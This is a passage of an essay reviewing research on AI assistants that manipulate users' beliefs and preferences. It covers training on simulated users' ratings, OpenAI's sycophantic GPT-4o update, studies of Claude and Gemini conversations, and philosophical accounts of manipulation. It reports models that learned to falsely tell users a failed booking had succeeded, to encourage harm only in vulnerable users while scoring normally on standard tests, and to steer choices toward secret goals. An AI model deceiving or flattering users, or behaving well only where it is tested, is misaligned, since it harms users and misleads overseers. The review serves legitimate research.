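Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers optimise a model for users' ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

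In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them. In another set, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

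Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made these users much more likely to go ahead. A last group asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones. The original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about risky choices, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

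In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many people would rate a difficult truth higher. So Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Users whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those whose backgrounds suggested independence rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage the first group while advising everyone else appropriately, even when the first group made up only 2% of users. It did so even when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

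A hypothetical example shows why training would favour a model that encourages harm only in vulnerable users. Suppose vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time, while the rates for other users are 10% and 70%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that is always honest gets 69.2% approval and one that always encourages harm gets 11.6%. A model that encourages harm only in the vulnerable users gets 70.4%. This is 1.2 percentage points more than the honest model gets, and the entire gain comes from the vulnerable users.

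Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. Williams and colleagues also mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the test scores, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

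Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, though not always. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming success, but it then learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. A user falsely told that her booking had succeeded would soon discover that she had no ticket, but she might never suspect that the model mentioned the weather because the booking had failed.

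The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified encouraging harm as being for the user's own good. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its reply, so it is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone. But reading it might falsely reassure a developer.

The experiment is an early demonstration with artificial users. The researchers decided what those users would reward, and they acknowledge that the conversations about risky choices were unrealistic, because users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and then gave better ratings. They found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They have no results with real people, and training a model on real people's feedback in this way would be costly and could be unethical.

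The study by Williams and colleagues also provides little evidence about changing what users want. The therapy users wanted drugs before the conversation started, and the model indulged them. The booking replies changed a belief, and the advice about smoking steered a choice. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, did not help the model find slower forms of influence. It was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm compared with training over one or two turns. The model therefore learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had, which wins approval faster than changing their wants, as the feed changed Bob's.

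### The GPT-4o update

About five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

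The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. But according to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The same kind of shift in weights changes the outcome in the landlord example.

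OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead largely because the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured the same sort of approval that training had rewarded.

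This episode is the best public evidence that users' ratings can make a deployed assistant worse for its users, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures. OpenAI also released the changes together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The account describes how the model behaved but doesn't measure the effect on users.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But optimizing for satisfaction over a longer period can also reward a system for changing what the user wants, as it did with Bob. OpenAI later promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, which avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on satisfaction.

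### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often assistants lead people astray in ordinary use and whether people mind, two questions still open after two years of warnings about sycophancy. The researchers were at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. Their main sample was 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025.

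They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each problem. An assistant creates a potential for distorted beliefs when it confirms a user's belief that the government is following him. If a woman keeps asking whether her partner's behaviour is wrong and accepts every answer, the potential is for distorted value judgements. People create a potential for distorted actions when they hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote.

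Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for each level of severity:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis, and the problems were more common in these conversations.

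To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations. Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" for a severe case would count as within one level. The study is more reliable about which problems are common than about exact rates, and it covers only one company's assistant.

When assistants distorted beliefs, they much more often agreed too readily with a user's suggestion, and the user then built on the answer, than invented facts, which they seldom did. For value judgements and actions, users typically asked for a verdict or a script and accepted what they got. Anthropic stresses that these users gave up their judgement voluntarily and were not passive victims of manipulation. Sharma and colleagues also note that deference need not be harmful, as when a patient defers to a good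 doctor.

Some of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs of actual harm. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs of distorted beliefs, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that the assistant had confirmed. Others regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to tell the assistant.

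Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made a judgement that wasn't true to them, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

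Developers can therefore learn from ratings about harm that users recognise, but someone who has come to believe a false story has no reason to complain about it. A person whose wants had changed would be in a similar position, as Alice was. The comparison is limited, though, because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message.

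The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for these problems grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. People may also have submitted fewer ratings about basic mistakes as assistants made fewer of them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

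Training may not reinforce these patterns despite their high ratings, because companies don't train on raw ratings alone. The researchers tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 responses, and the researchers kept the one the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, choosing from more responses should have raised the proportion of them selected, but it hardly changed in either direction. The preference model neither encouraged the problem, as raw ratings might have, nor did much to prevent it.

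Distorted value judgements are the study's closest category to changed wants. But the study defines a judgement as distorted when it conflicts with the person's own values. If months of conversation had changed those values, her new judgements would match them and would not count as distorted. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not have followed such a change in any one person.

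### Writing, advice and company

To learn how an assistant affects people, researchers need to give comparable people different assistants, because transcripts can't show what people would have thought or done without the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues did this for writing in *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023). According to a summary by Sharma and colleagues, working with an opinionated model shifted the opinions expressed in the finished texts.

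What someone writes with an assistant is a choice that might not reflect a belief or a want, since a person in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without agreeing with it. According to the paper's title, users' views changed too, which is a stronger claim. The work on choice blindness suggests how this could happen, because the Swedish voters defended answers that they wrongly thought were their own. Someone who has accepted an assistant's sentence has a better reason than those voters had to regard the words as their own. As in the experiments on feeds, though, a shift in opinion doesn't show whether a belief or a want has changed.

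Personal advice raises the same difficulty. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues report that discussing a real conflict with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. This is a change in what people intended to do. A man who no longer means to apologise to his brother may now believe he was in the right, or he may care less about getting on with him. In the first case, hearing the brother's side might restore the intention. In the second it might not, and the model would have changed something that mattered more to him.

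The title of another 2025 trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, states its main results: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Following advice is again a choice, which people might make because the assistant had influenced their goals, or because their goals were unchanged and they thought the advice would help.

Research on AI companions comes closer to measuring a want, because it can track how much people want the assistant itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to models with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour and followed how they responded over time. The researchers varied this "dose" with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that can strengthen or weaken a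 trait.

People generally found relationship-seeking models more appealing than purely functional ones, but the appeal did not keep increasing as models became more relationship-seeking. Too much emotional display, or claims by the model to have lived through things, may have put people off. Relationship-seeking models appealed to people immediately but lost some of that appeal with repeated use, while people gradually came to like models that avoided a relationship more.

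People can want something without liking it. A man may open a companion app every night although the conversations now bore him, just as a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues connect their results to research on dependency, where people in severe cases keep pursuing something despite the harm it does them. If an operator measures success by how often people come back, a model that strengthens the urge to return will look successful even if people enjoy it less. The operator could detect this from ratings of each conversation, but only by comparing them with use over a long period. Sharma and colleagues report that neither Kirk's research nor Luettgau's trial found clear long-term benefits for psychological health or well-being.

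Because this appeal fades, influence is also harder to measure. The jazz listener's taste moved steadily in one direction, but a taste for a warm and attentive chatbot may rise quickly and then fall. An operator who tested such a chatbot for a week might conclude that people had come to prefer it, when a longer trial would have shown them losing interest. Even a lasting desire to use an assistant would not show whether talking to it had changed what a person wanted from her work, her friends or her evenings.

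### Google DeepMind's test of harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of experiments, in which the assistant had a goal of its own. Its nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

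A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges while it tried to move them towards a secret goal, such as favouring the riskier fund. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the rest, the model had the same kind of goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use these techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

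Participants could then act on their views. Those who had discussed a policy could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. Those in the finance studies could stake a bonus on their investment plan, and those in the health studies could spend part of theirs on a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants thought they were spending real money.

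The results differed by subject. In the finance studies, people who talked to Gemini changed their allocations in the intended direction more often than people who read the cards, and they were more willing to stake their bonus. In the policy studies, Gemini had more effect than the cards on opinions and petitions, but not on donations. In the health studies, it did not change what people did. Without the instruction to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening a view that people already held, perhaps because the cards looked like reviews from other customers. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

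Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had not. These rates are approximate, because the model that did the searching agreed with human judges in about 95% of clearer cases but only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

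More manipulation usually didn't mean more influence. On most measures, the two versions of Gemini influenced people about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups with more. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Still, counting manipulative phrases would be a poor way for a developer to measure how much a model influences people.

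The comparison with the cards shows that a conversation can have more effect than printed arguments, but this might be because people pay more attention when they can ask questions. Only the comparison between the two versions of Gemini isolates the effect of manipulation, and the differences there were mostly small.

The researchers call their main measure belief change, but it may also capture changes in what people want. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum to make the most profit over five years. Their goal was fixed, so a new allocation reflects a new belief about returns. The health studies come closer to measuring wants. One sleeping tablet worked quickly but could leave people groggy in the morning, and the other was slower and gentler. A participant who switched to the fast one may have come to believe that grogginess was unlikely, or she may have minded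 it less, which is closer to a changed want. Her rating would be the same in either case, and the study did not check whether the change lasted.

### When a sponsor sets the goal

Commissions, as well as users' approval, can reward an assistant for influencing people. For example, a hotel chain might pay the company that runs the assistant for every booking. The traveller's satisfaction would then matter to the company only so far as it kept her using the service. If she preferred small family hotels, the commission would reward the assistant for talking her out of that preference, whereas a reward for approval would encourage sycophantic agreement.

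A sponsor can also gain more from changing what a user wants than from steering each choice. Suppose a woman takes ten trips, and the assistant can persuade her to use the sponsor's hotels on 30% of them. The sponsor can expect three bookings. If the assistant instead spends the first two trips praising the chain, without getting a booking, she may grow fond enough of it to choose it for 80% of the remaining eight. The sponsor can then expect 6.4 bookings, and the assistant no longer has to persuade her each time. These numbers are invented, but the logic is the same as for Bob, with the sponsor's revenue in place of his satisfaction.

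The DeepMind experiments suggest that a sponsor could influence users with little effort. In the version without manipulative instructions, Gemini received a secret goal and permission to argue for it honestly. Akbulut and colleagues point out that such instructions can look innocuous, yet they were enough to shift people's investments and their willingness to stake a bonus, without retraining the model. A company could give an assistant a commercial goal in the same way, by adding a sentence to its standing instructions.

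The experiments still differ from advertising. Nobody was selling the funds, and participants saw no label disclosing that the advice was paid for. Such a label might make people more sceptical, or they might ignore it. Participants also had only one conversation, about products they had never heard of, whereas someone who books hotels can weigh an assistant's advice against years of experience. The results support the idea that an assistant with a hidden goal can steer a choice, but they don't show that a sponsor can use one to create loyal customers.

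### Which links have been observed

OpenAI has confirmed that it used users' ratings in training a deployed assistant, and it thinks they probably made the assistant more sycophantic. This could happen because people tend to approve of conversations that put their judgement at risk, as the ratings of Claude show. The test of Anthropic's preference model suggests that other parts of training can offset the effect. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how each company combines its training signals, which outsiders usually can't see.

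Assistants can also change what people do and what they say they think, at least over one conversation. Experiments have shown this for investments, political opinions and plans to make up after a quarrel. But in most of these experiments the researchers chose how the assistant would behave, so the results don't show that ordinary training would produce the same influence. In the work by Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned its behaviour through training, but only with simulated users.

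The evidence is weakest on what distinguishes preference manipulation from ordinary persuasion. None of these studies shows that an assistant gave people a lasting new want, or that such a want made them easier to satisfy and so raised the assistant's score. The work on relationship-seeking models comes closest because it followed the same people over time, but it found that their initial liking for the assistant tended to fade.

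## Telling help from manipulation

A music teacher who gets a bored pupil to love Bach has changed what the pupil wants. Doctors do the same when they persuade patients to care about their blood pressure, as do friends who take a reluctant friend hiking until he starts to enjoy it. People are usually glad of such changes afterwards. But Alice was also glad of what her assistant did, so a person's gladness can't be enough to tell help from manipulation.

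For comparison, suppose Alice is tired of craving fast food and hires a coach to change her tastes. The coach first explains the whole plan. Alice will eat a little of the same vegetables every few days, learn to cook them, and stop keeping crisps in the house. The plan relies more on exposure and habit than on argument, and the coach gets a bonus if Alice likes vegetables after six months. She does, and she is pleased. Most people would call this help, so a test that counts the coach as a manipulator is probably too strict. But a test that clears both the coach and the assistant has missed whatever seemed wrong with the assistant.

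*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) separates two questions: what manipulation is, and when and why it is wrong. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" would answer both, but we would then have to know which influences are wrong before we could call any of them manipulation. Most philosophers have therefore looked for another feature that manipulative influences share and that might explain what is wrong with them.

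### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to exert a hidden influence on someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count an influence as hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

This definition fits many of the cases that worry people. Suppose a betting app detects that a man gambles more after quarrelling with his wife and sends him offers on those evenings. He sees the offers but doesn't know why they arrive when they do. If he knew, he could mute his phone or at least be on his guard. The definition also separates manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, since people generally know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

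But some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows two examples from other philosophers. In the first, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In the second, a man is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he does not hide that he wants her to relapse.

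Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that these are not manipulation. If the colleague cannot resist the drink, her rival has coerced her. If she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason, and the decision was still hers. This keeps the definition consistent, but it means a man who deliberately exploits a colleague's addiction has either coerced her or merely given her a bad reason, and neither description seems right.

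Other philosophers say the manipulator has to hide an intention rather than the influence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, where both the nagging and its purpose are obvious. An influence also isn't manipulative just because someone fails to notice it. Klenk points out that a nurse who assists in an operation affects the patient without the patient's awareness, but doesn't manipulate the patient.

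### Bypassing or misdirecting reason

Manipulation may differ from help in that it bypasses a person's reason, but very little would count as manipulation if it had to do so completely. Guilt trips, flattery and peer pressure all leave the target able to think about what to do. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case of bypassing reason if it worked as well as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't.

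A looser version that included any influence that works by something other than reasons would include too much. A smoker may learn nothing new from photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, and a smart suit is little evidence of how someone will do a job, but neither seems manipulative. The coach's tastings would also count as manipulation, because eating courgettes every few days isn't an argument for liking them.

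Moti Gorin objects to the view that manipulation must bypass reasoning, because manipulators often depend on their target's ability to reason. For example, a politician may use biblical references in his speeches so that religious voters will think he is like them. The voters have to recognise the references, conclude that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him. Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to follow the reasons there are, whether or not it bypasses anyone's reasoning.

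Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals for those states. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he makes him jealous of a faithful wife. Nagging was a difficulty for this account, because a parent who gives in to a child may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. Whether nagging and peer pressure work that way is still disputed.

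Another question is who decides what the ideals are. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer because it defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. On the 1996 version, someone manipulates by trying to induce a state that he himself considers faulty, so a fanatic who sincerely thinks everyone ought to panic would not be manipulating the people he frightens. The condition is also hard to apply to a recommender system, which may have nothing like an opinion about which emotions suit a situation.

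Other philosophers use an objective standard, judging influence by whether the belief or emotion really is faulty. This works well for beliefs. If a chatbot tells a user that her booking went through when it didn't, it has given her a false belief, whatever its own internal states. The standard is harder to apply to wants. No fact about opera makes it a mistake to like it, and someone who stops caring much about living to 90 may have made no error. Judging a changed want by this standard requires a theory of which wants are good, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about manipulation.

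### Indifference to the person's reasons

Klenk's own account doesn't require a theory of good wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator uses a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the other person any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. His example is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to, regardless of whether the story is true. They may not be trying to make anyone believe something false.

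An account of manipulation that does not require intention suits machines better than Noggle's 1996 account. Klenk discusses such manipulation in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, which describes recommender systems and generative AI as sources of influence that is neither intended nor accidental. When developers train a model on approval alone, training favours whatever replies win approval, whether or not they give the user a reason for anything. A researcher can establish this from what the training rewarded, without settling whether the model has intentions.

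The drawback is that much ordinary kindness is indifferent in this sense. A host who jokes to put a shy guest at ease picks the joke because it will work, even though it gives the guest no reason to relax. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, accepts that soothing someone's insecurities like this is manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Anyone who accepts his view needs a second test to identify the manipulation that is bad.

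### Harm

Harm is an obvious candidate for that second test. If Alice's new diet damages her health, her family and her doctor have a definite reason to object to it.

People can object to manipulation even when it does them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He was probably right to do it, but it would have been better to stop her honestly. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms its target, there would be nothing to regret here. Harm seems to make manipulation worse, but it doesn't seem to be the only thing wrong with it.

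Changing what someone wants also makes harm harder to judge. Liver damage is measurable, but whether a shorter and more relaxed life is worse for Alice depends partly on what she cares about, which the assistant changed.

### Consent and preferences about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinguished by having desires about their own desires. He compared two addicts who both take a drug. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is happy to have it and wants it to move him. Endorsing a desire is a meta-preference, and several proposals for telling good influence from bad rely on meta-preferences.

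Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that studying the causes of preference changes can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recipe service that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him. The same service could wrong another man who dislikes mushrooms and wants to stay that way. It could also wrong the first man by showing him only recipes without mushrooms, since that would keep him from acquiring the taste he wants.

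Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how an item would change a user and ask beforehand whether she minds, much as film classifications warn people what a film contains. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest in their 2023 paper on manipulation that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. They point out that the company may not like the answers, and that some meta-preferences might be wrong to respect.

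Even if the user welcomes a change, she may object to how it came about. Franklin and colleagues call wishes about the method *preference-change preferences*. A man who wants to like mushrooms might take a cookery course but refuse hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal methods because they leave people unable to understand why they have their preferences.

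Consent explains well why the coach is acceptable, but it can be manufactured. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her other preferences with her full agreement. Frankfurt's contented addict shows that endorsement may prove little, since the drug itself could have made him content. Ashton and Franklin's partial answer is that meta-preferences are more stable. A new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but it might take something like a chronic illness to change her wish to be healthy. An assistant that someone talks to every day for years has far more opportunity to change that wish than a burger bar does, but Ashton and Franklin say it is an open question how easily a machine could do it.

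Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who vaguely wishes he liked poetry is still entitled to spend the evening watching football. Children cannot consent to most of what shapes them. A parent who raises a child to be kind changes what the child wants without meaningful permission, but few people would call that manipulation.

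### Approval before and after

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He has socialist ideals and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that wealth and age will change his mind. So he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, which he does in middle age.

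When Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests, she put it in much the same position as the wife. If approval *beforehand* is what counts, both should refuse. A judgement made beforehand has the great advantage that the influence cannot have produced it. But the earlier person may not know enough to judge well. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Someone who refuses such a change in advance does not know what it would be like to have changed.

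Approval *afterwards* is better informed, but it is also what a manipulator would aim for. Carroll and colleagues considered a scoring rule that lets the final version of a person judge everything that has happened. Under this rule, even a machine that plans only one step ahead scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it shows him the theories, the converted Bob gives that step 100 in hindsight, whereas the original Bob would give doing nothing 10. The original Bob's objection counted once under real-time reward, but it doesn't count under this rule.

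One possible test is to require approval from both the earlier and the later self. Carroll and colleagues examine a strict version, in which every self the person could become must judge the machine's behaviour to be at least as good as inaction. This protects Bob, but it also forbids the AI trainer from nudging Diana off the sofa, because Diana objects when she is tired.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a less strict approach. When people make decisions that will change their values, he argues, they should take a weighted average of how good each option is according to their past, present and future selves. Suppose that Alice's earlier self gives a future of healthy eating 8 out of 10 and a future of carefree fast food 1. In the healthy future, her later self still worries and gives her life a 6. In the fast-food future, her later self gives it a 9. If w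 is the weight of her earlier self's view, the two futures score

healthy eating: 8w + 6(1 − w)
fast food: 1w + 9(1 − w)

The fast-food future scores higher only if w is below 0.3, so the verdict on the assistant depends on a weight that the example doesn't specify. Pettigrew was also writing about people who choose for themselves. Alice would be entitled to give her future self's contentment a weight of 80%, but it is much less clear that a company may make that choice for her.

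### How the preference came about

Frankfurt's two addicts differ in what they think of their craving now. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), argued that the history of a desire also matters. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her judgement must also be free from self-deception and from anything that impairs her ability to reflect.

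This helps distinguish cases that look identical from the outside. Two women might love opera, one because she went every month to keep her sister company, and the other because a hypnotist implanted the taste without asking her. The first can look back at how her taste developed without minding, but the second will probably be horrified by how hers did, even if she still enjoys opera.

The weak point is the requirement that nothing has impaired her reflection. If the hypnotist also gave her a relaxed attitude to hypnosis, she will not mind what happened. Christman would say her reflection no longer counts, because the hypnotist has interfered with it. But teachers and friends also shape how people reflect, so he needs a way to tell interference from education, which is much the same problem as telling manipulation from help.

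Many ordinary tastes also have unflattering origins. Someone may like a song because it was on the radio all summer, or a brand of tea because her grandmother bought it. Most people can learn this about themselves calmly. Christman's test sensibly counts these tastes as their own, but it would also pass an influence as arbitrary as the radio's if the person doesn't mind it.

### No "true" preference underneath

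Asking what the person *really* wants may not settle these disputes, because people may not have stable preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise this problem in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticize a kind of economics that treats inconsistent choices as errors and tries to work out what people would choose without the errors. In their view, this amounts to imagining that each human being contains a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences, cut off from the world by a faulty psychology. They find no good evidence that such an agent exists.

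A canteen customer takes whichever food is at eye level. An economist who wants to help her might ask what she would choose with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that she could know everything about apples and cake, reason faultlessly, and still feel more like eating whichever one she is looking at. Because this involves no mistake in reasoning, correcting her mistakes will not reveal which food she "truly" prefers.

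If they are right, any test that compares the influenced preference with a true one has no standard to use. It becomes hard to say that a feed corrupted someone's real taste, or that a coach uncovered it. The same problem affects the objective version of Noggle's account wherever it needs a correct desire, and any measure of harm based on what the person would want under ideal conditions.

The objection weakens the other tests less. Whether Alice knew what her assistant was doing and whether she agreed to it are ordinary questions of fact. She actually gave the original instruction, so one can compare it with her later wishes without claiming that it came from a deeper self. The objection does remove one easy reason for siding with the earlier Alice, that she was the real one. But it does not show that every preference deserves equal weight. A man who asks for help to stop gambling has given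 others a reason to help him, even if his request does not come from a deeper self.

### Four things to measure in a machine

To test whether a system manipulates people, a developer needs something to measure. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Researchers can draw a causal diagram to establish an *incentive*, but they have to decide what the diagram's parts are, and the boundary between a user's beliefs and her preferences is often unclear. Carroll and colleagues also warn against looking only at the objective. A language model that imitates manipulative writing learned to do so from its training data, so researchers have to examine the whole training process.

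*Intent* is harder to define precisely. Carroll and colleagues tie it to planning and discuss several definitions. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better, according to its own world model and goals. Ashton's definition, based on criminal law, also requires that the system can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

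Help is hard to tell from manipulation because nobody can directly read what a language model expects or is trying to achieve. Its model of the world, if it has one, is spread across billions of numbers. That model may also use different concepts from people, so a researcher who found a plan to change a user might not recognize it. A system trained by trial and error may have learned that certain posts are followed by more clicks without representing the user's mind at all.

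Kasirzadeh and Evans defined an indirect test for feeds, in which researchers retrain the system on simulated users whose preferences it cannot change. If the system then behaves differently, this is evidence of something like planning, although training could also produce the difference without any planning by the finished system.

An incentive to manipulate is easier to establish than intent, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on its incentive, and a system without one may manipulate people by chance. A test that required both an incentive and an observed harmful effect would still count some accidents as manipulation, such as when a system trying out actions at random misleads someone once and never does it again.

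Treating every incentive to influence people as a fault would also rule out useful machines. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that learns which order of maths exercises teaches pupils best. The system has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't change them. An incentive is therefore better treated as a sign of where to look for manipulation than as proof of it. Developers can check for the incentive before anyone uses the system.

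To measure *covertness*, researchers could ask users whether they noticed the influence. But the question may prompt people to say yes, and users can be wrong about how a system works. Even the developers may not understand a strategy that the system has learned. Researchers could instead test how well users predict what the system will do, on the assumption that people who understand it are harder to influence covertly. It is also unclear what users need to be aware of. Someone may know that she is talking to an AI without knowing that its makers trained it on thumbs-up ratings. Few users know the details of any system's training, so a definition that required such knowledge would make almost all software covert.

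Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Ashton and Franklin disagree, and hold that people can know they are being manipulated and how. The example of the openly cruel colleague suggests that Ashton and Franklin are right.

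Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing a user with how she was at the start treats every change as damage, even learning something from the news. It is better to compare her with how she would have changed without the system, but someone still has to choose that baseline, just as someone chose the random feed in the recommender simulation. Even if she would have become more extreme without the system, that doesn't make extremism a healthy baseline.

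### The assistant and the coach compared

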